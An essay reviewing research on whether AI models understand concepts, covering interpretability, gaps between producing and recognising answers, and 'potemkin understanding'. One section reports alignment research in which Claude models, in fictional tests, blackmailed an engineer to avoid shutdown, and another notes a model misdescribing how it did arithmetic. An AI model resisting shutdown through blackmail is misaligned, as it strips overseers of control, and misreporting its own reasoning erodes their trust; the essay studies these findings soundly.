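At each stage of processing, a network's state is a long list of numbers. Researchers search these numbers for patterns, often called features, that correspond to particular concepts. If the same pattern appears both when a robot's network recognises that a cup is between two others and when it is about to put a cup there, one representation may serve both abilities. The overlap between Mordatch's concept codes for finding red things and for turning things red is evidence of this kind.

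A pattern can accompany an ability without contributing to it. A speedometer's needle rises and falls with a car's speed, but pushing the needle doesn't make the car go faster. To find out whether a pattern contributes to an ability, researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the ability changes too.

In the simplest case, a feature is a direction in the network's list of numbers. If x is the network's state and v is the direction for "between", with a length of one, researchers can remove the feature like this:

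x′ = x − (x · v)v

The product x · v measures how strongly the feature for "between" is present. In a toy network with three numbers, let x = (3, 4, 1) and v = (1, 0, 0). The feature then has a strength of 3, and removing it leaves (0, 4, 1). If the direction for "beside" is (0, 0, 1), adding 3 in that direction gives (0, 4, 4), which replaces "between" with "beside".

If the robot uses the same representation of "between" to describe where a cup is and to place it, removing that representation should harm both abilities. Replacing it with the representation of "beside" should make the robot call a cup "beside" when it is between, and put it beside when told to put it between. If the robot has a separate representation for each ability, changing one should leave the other ability intact. The researchers would also need to test an unrelated concept, such as "above", because if the robot failed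 on that too, they might only have damaged its vision.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a similar experiment with words. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages, including some for smallness and some for opposites, while other features represented which language to answer in.

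The researchers then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. When they replaced "small" with "hot", it gave the word for "cold" in each language. A table with separate entries for English, French and Chinese would not behave like this, because changing its English entries would not affect its Chinese ones.

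This is some of the best evidence so far that a language model has a reusable component for a concept. It resembles transfer, since the same features work in three systems of symbols. It doesn't compare performing with recognising, because every prompt required the model to produce a word. A natural next step would be to make the same change and then ask the model whether "big" is the opposite of "small". If it answered no and accepted "little" instead, the same features would be serving both performance and recognition.

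Earlier work found that a language model can represent a situation as well as a concept. Chen, Grimm and colleagues describe a model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. From its internal state, researchers could work out which pieces were on which squares, although the model had never seen a board. When they altered this internal record, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using the record to choose its moves.

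In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Beckmann and Queloz propose fitting such findings into three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when it forms a feature that connects the different appearances of one thing or property. It understands the state of the world when it tracks facts and how they change, as the Othello model did. It has principled understanding when it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact rule that accounts for them. For "between", these would be a feature that responds to the relation among both cups and towns, an up-to-date record of which cup is between which others, and a rule that covers arrangements new to the model.

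They also stress that a model may use several mechanisms at once, as in the Anthropic study. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the size of the answer while separately looking up the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. The look-up worked like a small table, but the model also used it outside arithmetic exercises, for example to work out the year of a journal volume. People memorise their times tables too, and Block's machine was unintelligent because it relied on look-up alone.

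When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, in which you carry the one. Asking a machine to explain itself is therefore no substitute for examining its internal workings. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) found a mismatch between explanation and action in two engineering tasks: improving how a compiler turns code into a running program, and choosing the settings for training a model. In the task where the real causes were mostly hidden, language models acted successfully more often than they explained the reason correctly, by 31 percentage points. Where the causes were easier to observe, they explained correctly more often than they acted successfully, by 30 points. The total difference of 61 points has a wide margin of error, from about 33 to 91, and comes from only two tasks. The explanations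 sounded equally coherent whether or not they were right.

### Where the names come from

Internal evidence can also mislead, because a network's features do not come labelled "between" or "opposite". The Anthropic researchers named features by looking at the passages in which each was most active and the words it made more likely. If every example they had of "between" showed an object exactly halfway, they could easily give that name to a feature for midpoints. A test built from the same examples would have the same flaw, so its score would seem to confirm the wrong name.

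Chen, Grimm and colleagues point out that claims about what is inside a system are often indirect, because they rest on its performance or on correlations. One of their examples is a model trained on taxi routes that predicted them well. Researchers concluded that its internal map contained impossible streets, but they inferred this from sequences of the model's predictions. Even a faultless map might not be enough for understanding. We would hesitate to say that somebody understood Newton's law of gravitation if they kept misapplying it, even if a scan found the law encoded in their brain.

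Looking inside a model can still answer questions that its score leaves open. It can show that the model uses one mechanism where two would have given the same score, or that it counts corners rather than sides. It can also suggest new cases on which the model ought to fail. But the methods are far from complete, and the Anthropic researchers said theirs gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. No result of this kind would persuade Searle that a model understands. He imagined a man working a system of water pipes that copied every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain, and he thought neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

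Roitblat (2024), in *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, thinks that machines could understand, and suggests looking inside them for such things as representations of objects and causes, a grasp of what follows from what, and judgements of similarity that change with the context. He argued that the language models of the time had none of these, only statistics about words. In one example, ChatGPT said that a kilogram of feathers and a pound of lead weigh the same, apparently because the question resembled the familiar riddle about a pound of each. The Anthropic results make his general claim hard to maintain, because a representation of opposites that works in both English and Chinese is more than a record of which English words occur together, even if the model learned it from such patterns.

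Roitblat also warns against treating his criteria "as tests to be passed", because a model might meet them without understanding. He compares inferring understanding from success to concluding that Mickey stole the cookies because the cookies are missing. The missing cookies don't prove that Mickey stole them, but they do make it more likely, and how much more likely depends on who else could have taken them.

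## Whether performing and recognising go together

Ryle thought that anyone competent to judge a knot must know something about tying one. People who see understanding as a set of connected abilities generally expect performing and recognising to support each other in this way. If the two abilities don't, a machine that passes a test of one may be very bad at the other. Today's language and image models are good test cases because they do both kinds of task and researchers can train either ability without the other.

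Comparing a model's scores on performing and recognising a concept doesn't settle whether the two abilities depend on each other. Most people can recognise thousands of tunes and hum only a few dozen, but they may well use the same memory of a tune for both. The ability view predicts that improving or damaging one ability will affect the other, not that the scores will be equal. Most studies, however, have compared scores.

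### The generative AI paradox

In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), Peter West and colleagues argued that models had learned to produce expert-looking work without a matching ability to understand it. In people, they wrote, producing such work is usually the harder of the two. They put their hypothesis as a formula:

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

Here g is how well someone performs a task t, u is how well they do on tests of understanding for that task, and ε is a margin large enough to matter. So if a person and a model write equally good summaries, the person should be clearly better at telling good summaries from bad ones. The formula can hold even if the model is better at recognising than at performing. For example, a model that scored 70 at performing and 80 at recognising would fit it, as long as people who scored 70 at performing scored 95 at recognising.

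West and colleagues tested this in two ways. In one, which they called selective evaluation, a model answered a question in its own words and, separately, picked the right answer from a list. They tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries and common sense. Crowd workers judged the written answers and took the multiple-choice tests themselves. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the models beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them, and on 7 both models did.

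The researchers measured human accuracy in this design, but they didn't test the same people on both abilities. For writing, they used the datasets' reference answers, which other people had written earlier. The comparison therefore can't show that the two abilities go together in any one person. West and colleagues also found that performing and recognising were more closely linked in humans than in GPT-4, but they compared scores across tasks, not across individuals.

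The most striking result came from a summarising task. GPT-4 picked the right summary 100 per cent of the time when the wrong ones belonged to other documents, but only 19 per cent of the time when they were subtly wrong. People remained accurate. Random guessing among five or fewer options would score at least 20 per cent, so something must have drawn GPT-4 towards the wrong answers.

One possible cause of the fall is that GPT-4 wrote the hard options. For each one, the researchers changed one or two names or similar details in the source material and had GPT-4 write a response from the altered version, so only the right answer was in a human's words. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) cites studies in which models acting as judges favoured their own writing, and a preference of that kind could explain part of the fall.

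In the other design, interrogative evaluation, a model wrote something and then answered questions about it. For example, it expanded a summary into an article and then had to pick the summary that fitted the article. The models often made mistakes, and people who answered the same questions about the models' texts made fewer. This time West and colleagues assumed without testing that people would be almost perfectly accurate about their own writing.

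Some of the mistakes the researchers list are also debatable. GPT-4 wrote a story in which two friends put up the walls and roof of a house and a third does the plumbing. When asked which came first, it answered that the story suggests the plumbing came later. The researchers marked this wrong because builders usually put pipes in before they finish the walls, but GPT-4's answer seems a fair reading of the story.

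The experiments with pictures used different systems for the two abilities. Midjourney drew the pictures, and versions of another program, CLIP, chose which of two pictures fitted a description. Even a poor result from CLIP therefore could not show that a single system can draw pictures well but recognise them badly.

West and colleagues also found a gap in the opposite direction. They asked GPT-4 to write text that followed strict rules, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the tenth. It was often better at checking whether a text followed the rules than at writing one that did.

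### Facts that models accept before they can state them

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found the same reversed gap for factual knowledge. They trained eight open models, from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families, on 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Each fact appeared in ten differently worded sentences. At each stage they asked the models to name the cure and, separately, to say whether a suggested cure was right. The training contained no questions of either kind.

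All eight models learned to check the facts before they learned to state them. For a while, a model could check an answer with accuracy well above chance but almost never produce it. The gap usually closed with more training, although it persisted throughout in the smaller Phi model.

Davidson and colleagues got better evidence of whether the abilities depend on each other when they went on to train the models on unrelated facts. The ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to check them declined slowly and then levelled off. In another experiment, they changed the answer in the training sentences. The models then stated only the new answer, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to check.

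If both tasks had relied on a single stored fact, changing that fact should have changed the results of both. But nothing in the new sentences ruled out the old answer, and a disease can have two cures, so accepting both answers isn't always a mistake. The researchers' test with the American pop charts avoids this problem, since only one song can hold a given place in a given week. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 were more likely to accept a wrong song if it had held that place a week earlier or later than if it was picked at random from the top ten.

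All of this concerns single facts, not concepts. Psychologists have long distinguished recalling a name from picking it out of a list, and the models may show a similar difference. That wouldn't imply that their ability to perform a concept such as "between" also differs from their ability to recognise it.

### Why the gap can run either way

A recognising score depends heavily on which wrong answers are offered alongside the right one. As Davidson and colleagues point out, it is much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than "London". GPT-4 scored 100 and 19 per cent on the same summarising task with different wrong answers, so researchers could have used that task to report a large gap between performing and recognising in either direction.

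How much freedom the performer has also matters. In *GuessBench* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash made acceptable pictures of things built in the block-building game Minecraft 80 per cent of the time, but identified only 40 per cent of the builds it was shown. Someone asked to draw a castle can choose the most obvious design, but has to work with whatever the builder made when asked to identify one.

Peyrichou (2026), in *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry*, makes a similar point about formal grammars, the sets of rules that define programming languages and simple models of human ones. If any grammatical sentence will do, a program can produce one by applying the rules until it has only words left, which takes time proportional to the sentence's length. Recognising a sentence means working out how the rules could have produced it. For a common class of grammars, a standard method takes time proportional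 to the cube of the length, so a sentence twice as long takes eight times as long to analyse. But if the program has to express a particular meaning in a particular form, producing a sentence can be as hard as recognising one, or harder. GPT-4's trouble with "soft", "beach" and "math" fits this account.

A model performing a task has more chances to go wrong when the answer is long. If it gets each of a hundred steps right 99 per cent of the time, it will get all of them right only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), while a yes-or-no verdict takes one word. Length can hurt recognising too. West and colleagues noticed that models asked to choose an option made most of their mistakes when the options were long.

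A language model can give a low probability to an answer it would judge correct because the answer is unusual. Similarly, most people asked to name a bird say "robin" or "sparrow", although they would agree that a cassowary is a bird. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) proposes correcting for how common each answer is before comparing a model's ability to produce answers with its ability to judge them. Training on the corrected scores raised the correlation between producing and judging by up to 27 percentage points over the best earlier method.

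Guessing distorts the comparison as well, because it helps with yes-or-no questions but would almost never produce the closing value of a stock index. Mancoridis and Hitzig correct for this in their own work:

adjusted score = (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

Correcting for guessing greatly changes Davidson and colleagues' results for leading models. They asked about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. On average, GPT-5.4 stated 45 per cent of the facts correctly and got 73 per cent of the checks right. Since guessing would get half the checks right, its adjusted score for checking is (0.73 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.46, almost the same as its 0.45 for stating. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 65 per cent of the facts correctly and got 83 per cent of the checks right, which gives an adjusted checking score of 0.66.

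Some gaps between giving and checking answers don't show up in the averages. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted the right score 80 per cent of the time and rejected a wrong one 88 per cent of the time. Its average for checking was 84 per cent, or 0.68 after the correction, which is still well above the 0.50 for giving the score. The gap for invented facts also remains after the correction, because those models checked facts well above chance when they could state almost none of them.

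Finally, training may favour one ability over the other. West and colleagues suggest that models produce so well because their training rewards them directly for reproducing text or images, and rewards understanding only where it helps with that. Later training can have the opposite effect, because a model that has learned to decline to answer when unsure will look worse at producing answers than one that guesses. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, declined to answer most of the production questions on the less well-documented facts, but no model declined any of the checking questions.

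### The same question in words and in pictures

Researchers can remove some of these differences by asking for the same thing in both forms. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, did this with models that both interpret and produce pictures. Each of their 646 items has a version to answer in words and a version to answer with a picture. One item shows three ducks and two other birds and asks the model to swap the numbers, either by writing "two ducks and three birds" or by drawing them. GPT-5-mini marked the answers, and its marks matched those of human markers on 92 per cent of a sample.

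Most models usually did better in words. The table gives the results for Bagel, an open model. The last column is the product of the first two scores, which is the share of items Bagel would get right in both forms if success in one were unrelated to success in the other.

| Bagel (per cent correct) | In words | In a picture | Both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 88.2 | 58.5 | 52.2 | 51.6 |
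| Numbers | 17.0 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Following instructions | 59.2 | 75.7 | 46.4 | 44.8 |
| Reasoning | 35.7 | 5.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

Bagel's two kinds of success overlapped hardly more than they would have by chance. This is surprising even if the two abilities are entirely separate, because some items are harder than others in both forms, and that alone should make the successes coincide. Other models showed different patterns. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 64.9 per cent of the instruction items right in both forms, above the 57.0 per cent expected by chance, but only 12.8 per cent of the reasoning items, below the 18.7 per cent expected.

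Wang and colleagues also taught models new facts, or changed old ones, in one form only. This often had little effect on the other form, where outdated knowledge tended to persist. These models may store knowledge of a thing in two places. *What Generation Knows* (2026) explains that designers increasingly give such models separate visual pathways, because interpreting a picture depends on its general meaning, while drawing one requires fine detail.

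Learning to produce pictures hasn't generally made models better at interpreting them. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) covered more than 30 models and found that those able to produce pictures usually did worse on standard tests of understanding than the models they were built from. As of October 2026, *What Generation Knows* describes the benefit to understanding as limited.

### Models that judge their own examples

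Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether models apply concepts such as Bayes' rule and heart attack in the same way when producing something as when judging it. They asked each model to produce something that fitted a description, such as an example of the concept or a deliberately faulty explanation, and then to judge whether it fitted. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. Mancoridis had already scored models for this kind of incoherence in a 2025 study.

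After the correction for chance, agreement averaged 0.89 when the model had produced a valid example and 0.67 when it had produced an intentionally invalid one. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 offered the six-yard line in a football stadium as an example of something with several attributes, such as being clearly marked, then denied that it had all of them. Some disagreement is noise, since repeating a test five times gave the usual result only about 92 per cent of the time.

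High agreement between performing and recognising is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. A model that accepts every example will accept its own valid ones, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated agreement from a tendency to say yes. A model can also apply the same wrong rule when performing and when recognising, as the toy version of "between" did with its midpoint.

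The medical results show that this is a practical concern. Models whose answers were more self-consistent also tended to repeat more clinical mistakes from a set confirmed by doctors, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' scores on medical exam questions. This pattern appeared only when comparing models, and a model's consistency on a particular concept did not predict its mistakes on that concept. With only ten models, other differences between them could easily explain the pattern.

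### Training one ability and testing the other

The most direct way to test whether one ability depends on the other is to train a model on only one of them. When Mordatch did this, learning to recognise a position carried over almost completely to producing it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with mathematics in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. For each of three small Qwen2.5 models, they trained one copy to solve problems, rewarding correct answers, and another only to judge whether its own solutions were right, rewarding correct verdicts.

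In the table, solving is the average score on six sets of problems, and checking is how accurately the models judged another model's solutions.

| Per cent correct | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to check | Checking, before training | Checking, trained to solve | Checking, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
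| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Models trained only to check solutions solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them. They also wrote much less, with the largest using about a quarter as much text per problem as the model of the same size trained to solve. Training models to solve problems helped them much less with checking. It had almost no effect on how well the smallest model checked solutions, and it made the middle-sized model worse at it.

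Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not bring a matching improvement in checking. But in their largest model, training in solving improved checking by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points gained from training in checking. The asymmetry could be limited to small models, although three sizes are too few to tell.

It is also doubtful that the checkers learned only to check. They wrote out their reasoning before judging each solution, and one good way to judge a solution is to solve the problem again, so the training may have given them plenty of practice at solving.

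### From giving advice to acting well

Something similar has happened with conduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used extra training to try to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional tests. In these tests, a model working on its own has a goal and an unethical way to pursue it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The experiments used older models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases before the extra training.

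The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 situations much like the tests, in all of which an AI declined to do wrong. This reduced misconduct only to 15 per cent. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained its values and reasons, misconduct fell to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much material, it fell to about 1 per cent.

The researchers then tried examples in which a user faced the dilemma, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule, and the AI only gave thoughtful advice. Training on these examples cut the model's own misconduct to about zero, which matched the best of the earlier training with one twenty-eighth of the text.

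Training on cases like the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misconduct in those audits. A developer who looked only at the original tests could have thought the two models were equally well behaved.

Advising someone else isn't quite the same as recognising an instance of a concept, but it does require judging which actions are acceptable. Here, practice at judging other people's choices changed what the model did when it had to choose, but nearly all the benefit depended on the quality of the advice. As the last step in making the training material, Claude revised each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without that revision, the trained model misbehaved in 19 per cent of cases.

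The original model also behaved well in most of the tests, so the advice may have made it use an existing ability more reliably instead of giving it a new one. Kutasov and colleagues similarly think that Claude had learned to behave well in conversations, but that in unfamiliar situations it fell back on the way AIs behave in the stories it had read. In support of this, they found that training on documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

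### An experiment that could settle it

A better test of "between" would use the same scenes for performing and recognising. To test performing, the researchers would remove the red cup and have the machine place it between the blue ones. To test recognising, they would leave the red cup on the table and ask the machine whether it was between the blue ones. Other machines and people would supply the wrong arrangements, so the machine would never judge its own work. The researchers would correct both scores for chance, since a cup dropped at random sometimes lands in the gap.

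The same people would do both versions, which would show how closely the two abilities go together in individual humans. Their scores would also help to make the two versions equally difficult. If people placed the cup correctly 95 per cent of the time but judged only 80 per cent of the scenes correctly, the researchers could replace some near misses with clearer cases until the two scores were about equal.

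The researchers would then train one copy of a model only to place cups, another only to judge scenes, and a third for just as long on an unrelated concept, such as "above". The third copy is a control, because any extra training might make a model better at following instructions. The copy trained to judge would have to answer only yes or no. If it wrote anything else, it might practise placing cups in words, as the mathematical checkers may have practised solving. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) uses the main part of this design for pictures, comparing versions of one language model trained only to understand pictures, only to produce them, or to do both.

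If the copy trained to judge became better at placing cups than the copy trained on "above", and the copy trained to place them became better at judging, the two abilities would support each other, as the ability view predicts. If only one copy improved at the other's task, as happened with the smaller Qwen models, passing one test would be stronger evidence than passing the other. If neither improved, researchers would have to test each ability separately.

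## Whether a few questions can stand for a whole concept

Researchers can test only a few of the cases that a concept such as "between" covers. Tests of people have the same limit, but a few questions seem to be enough. A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly will usually trust the pupil to recognise one, and probably to write a passable one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines when this kind of inference is safe and whether it holds for language models.

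They think a few questions can test people's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake every time, so one well-chosen question exposes it. But a question chosen to catch human mistakes may miss a mistake that no human makes.

### Keystones and potemkins

Let X be the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, including possible examples and definitions. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that marks each item in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*. Mancoridis and colleagues write F_h for the set of interpretations a person could have and F_l for the set a language model could have.

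A keystone, S, is a set of items that no human who misunderstands the concept would answer entirely correctly:

if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

Mancoridis and colleagues also require the set to be minimal, with no unnecessary items. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it gets everything in S right but f ≠ f\*. Each item it gets wrong is a potemkin. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

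Keystones are a valid test for models if every interpretation open to models is also open to people, or F_l ⊆ F_h. Mancoridis and colleagues give the condition as F_l = F_h, which is stronger than necessary. Suppose a model with interpretation f gets every item in S right. Since f belongs to F_l, it also belongs to F_h. The only member of F_h that gets every item in S right is f\*, so f = f\*, and the model understands the concept.

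The proof doesn't require models to be capable of every human mistake. If no model ever made the 5-8-5 mistake, the human and machine sets would differ, but the keystone would work just as well. It would also work if models made some mistakes that humans don't, provided each led to a wrong answer somewhere in S. The keystone fails when a model makes a mistake that is outside the human set and agrees with f\* on every item in S.

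A small example is the haiku, which the study defines as a three-line poem of five, seven and five syllables. For simplicity, suppose that 5-8-5 is the only mistake people make, and that a machine accepts 5-7-5 poems only when they are about nature.

| Is it a haiku? | 5-7-5, about a frog | 5-7-5, about a bus | 5-8-5, about a frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interpretation | yes | yes | no |
| Person who believes in 5-8-5 | no | no | yes |
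| Machine that insists on nature | yes | no | no |

The 5-7-5 poem about a frog is a keystone by itself, because the mistaken person rejects it. The machine accepts it and passes. Its potemkins are 5-7-5 poems about buses, tax returns and everything else outside nature. (The machine's rule isn't a silly one, since haiku traditionally refer to a season, but it is wrong by the study's definition.)

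Adding the bus poem to the test would catch this machine, but not one that accepted poems about frogs and buses and rejected those about trains. If the world had only twenty poems, there would be 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to sort them into haiku and others. A machine that sorted ten correctly could still have any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 interpretations, only one of which is right. So if a machine could have any interpretation, an adequate test would have to include every poem. A short test has to rely on some limit to the mistakes the test-taker can make.

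Language models surely have limits of this kind too, because training makes some mistakes far more likely than others. But nobody has a list of those mistakes comparable to what teachers have learned about pupils' mistakes over centuries.

### The three abilities as a keystone

A person who can put a cup between two others, pick out the cup that is between two others, and do both again with an unfamiliar tool almost certainly understands "between". It is hard to think of a way someone could misunderstand the concept and still pass all three tests. For people, then, performing, recognising and transferring a concept together make a plausible keystone.

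Each kind of task rules out only certain mistakes in a machine. A system that can sort arrangements but not make one will fail a performing task, and a system that can only repeat one memorised arrangement will fail a recognising task. A rule that depends on one body, such as a fixed sequence of joint movements, will fail a transfer task. But a machine that counted a cup as between two others only if all three were the same height could still pass every task, in any number of bodies, if all the cups used in the tests were the same height.

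Each of the three abilities can be tested with many different questions, whereas a keystone is a specific set of questions. Whether a test of all three is sufficient therefore depends on which arrangements, objects and bodies the examiners choose, and on which mistakes the machine might make. In the earlier formula for evidence, a keystone has a false-pass rate of zero among people, but we can't infer the rate among machines from that.

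The framework also assumes that each system has one fixed interpretation of a concept. A model that writes a haiku and then classifies it as not a haiku has no fixed interpretation, or at least isn't using one consistently. Mancoridis and colleagues call this incoherence and measure it separately.

### What the models could define and what they could use

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven language models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, nine were ideas from game theory and eleven were psychological biases. The researchers collected 3,159 labelled data points.

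The researchers used one keystone question for each concept, a request to define it. They marked the definitions themselves and judged 94.2 per cent of them correct. They then gave the models three kinds of task: classifying an example as an instance of the concept or not, generating an instance that met extra conditions, and editing an example, by changing it or filling a gap in it, so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

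In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft", though it correctly answered a separate question about whether the two words rhyme by saying they don't.

The potemkin rate is the share of questions that a model got wrong about concepts it had defined correctly. Overall, it was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classifying rate is on a different scale from the other two. A model that guesses will classify half the examples correctly, so the researchers doubled the error rate for classifying to make 1 mean no better than guessing. The models therefore misclassified 27.5 per cent of the examples.

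At least one critic has halved all three rates, which makes the models look much better at generating and editing than they were. The detailed results confirm that the researchers doubled only the classifying rate. Each model produced one example for each of the twelve literary techniques, and Claude 3.5 had a potemkin rate of 0.42, or five failures in twelve. If that figure had been doubled, it would have failed two and a half times. The models therefore got 60 per cent right in generating and 60 per cent in editing. (The conference version by Mancoridis and colleagues also prints 0.44 in one place as the overall rate for classifying. That must be a slip, since none of the seven models had a rate below 0.47.)

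The next table converts the rates for each subject into plain accuracy and takes a simple average over the seven models.

| Per cent correct after a correct definition | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 73 | 60 | 66 |
| Game theory | 79 | 29 | 58 |
| Psychological biases | 65 | 84 | 71 |

The models were much better at recognising ideas from game theory than at producing them, and the reverse was true of psychological biases. The tasks explain at least some of this difference. A game-theory task might require a three-by-three table of payoffs, with no number repeated and an exact number of outcomes in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. A model could understand that idea and still get the numbers wrong. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed all their generating tasks in game theory, which looks more like trouble meeting the conditions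 than nine separate misunderstandings.

To test whether models could recognise biases, the researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed each bias, and the majority decided. Sensible people can differ on whether a post about a secretive girlfriend shows "naive cynicism", so some of the models' errors here may be reasonable disagreements. The 60 per cent figure for editing mostly reflects game theory, because 630 of the 791 edits came from that subject.

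### Whether a definition is a keystone

People also recite definitions they can't use, as students often do in examinations. Many others have the opposite difficulty, like Ryle's sailor boy, who can tie knots but can't describe how. If a person can define the sunk cost fallacy correctly and still misapply it, a correct definition isn't a keystone for that concept. A model that does the same has failed in the way people do, so its mistakes aren't potemkins.

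Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipate the objection. They accept that we might want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times before deciding that the student understands it. So in a simulation, they required a model to define a concept and also classify up to four examples correctly. They counted the model as understanding the concept if it then got ten further questions right. This happened 19 per cent of the time when only the definition was required, and 40 per cent of the time when four examples were required as well.

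They call the improvement modest, but four extra questions doubled the rate, and getting all ten right is a strict standard. A system that got each question right 91 per cent of the time would get all ten right only about 39 per cent of the time (0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.39). Still, a true keystone would have raised the rate to 100 per cent, and a definition with four examples fell far short of that.

The study didn't give people the same tasks, so it can't show whether definitions are keystones for people. Instead, the researchers use selected examples to argue that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the models' mistakes. Some are persuasive, such as when GPT-4o stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, then couldn't name a length that would complete a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, although any length between 5 and 9 would work. But a few selected examples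 can't show how often people would fail across the whole set, and people missed about a third of Wasi and colleagues' open-ended spatial questions.

The doubling is a legitimate correction for guessing, though it has also been criticised for inflating the results. It is equivalent to the correction that Mancoridis and Hitzig later used. An accuracy of 72.5 per cent gives an adjusted score of 0.45, and one minus that is 0.55, which is also double the error rate of 27.5 per cent. But describing the result as a percentage of questions answered incorrectly was a mistake, because it may lead readers to think that the models got more than half of them wrong.

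### Incoherence and the "lower bound"

To measure incoherence, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce five instances and five non-instances of each concept, then asked each model in a separate conversation whether each of its own examples was an instance. The incoherence score is again twice the rate of disagreement. The paper's text gives a range from 0.02 to 0.64. The lowest score, for o3-mini, is 0.02 in the conference version and 0.03 in the table of another version. These scores mean that o3-mini contradicted itself between 1 and 2 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 32 per cent.

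The range is wider within single subjects. On game theory, Claude 3.5 scored 1.04, so it disagreed with itself slightly more often than chance. On psychological biases, three of the nine models scored 0.00, which doesn't fit the researchers' statement that they saw incoherence across all the models and domains they examined.

A contradiction shows that something went wrong, but the error may be only in the performance. GPT-4o was right to reject its own attempt to rhyme "out" with "soft". A person who writes a haiku, counts the syllables and finds one too many also rejects their own work, and Ryle would have counted this in their favour.

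The researchers' other procedure needs no human markers. They took questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice examination questions. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write and answer five more questions on the same concept, then make a copy of each answer with a subtle error added. The same model then marked all the answers without being told where they had come from. The researchers counted a potemkin whenever it marked an original answer wrong or an altered copy right. This happened for 31 per cent of the answers overall, which the researchers doubled to give a potemkin rate of 0.62. They call this rate a lower bound.

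They argue that a model that rejects its own answer has made at least one mistake, because either the answer or the rejection was wrong. If it approves a wrong answer, it has made two mistakes and the procedure counts none. The true number of mistakes should therefore be at least as high as the number counted.

In their own example, Claude correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather and another's mother's grandfather were brothers, and answered that the two people would be third cousins. Claude later marked this answer as incorrect, but it was right, because the brothers' parents were great-great-grandparents of both people.

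This establishes a lower bound on mistakes, but not on misunderstandings of the concept. Claude may have miscounted generations. A model might also write an ambiguous question, or reject a sound answer because of a small flaw in its explanation, since the instructions told it to approve only answers that were "completely correct". With the spoiled copies, a model might fail to introduce a real error and then rightly mark the copy as correct. A single multiple-choice question isn't a keystone even for people, because anyone can guess the answer, and some of the mistakes that follow a lucky guess will be due to ignorance of the concept.

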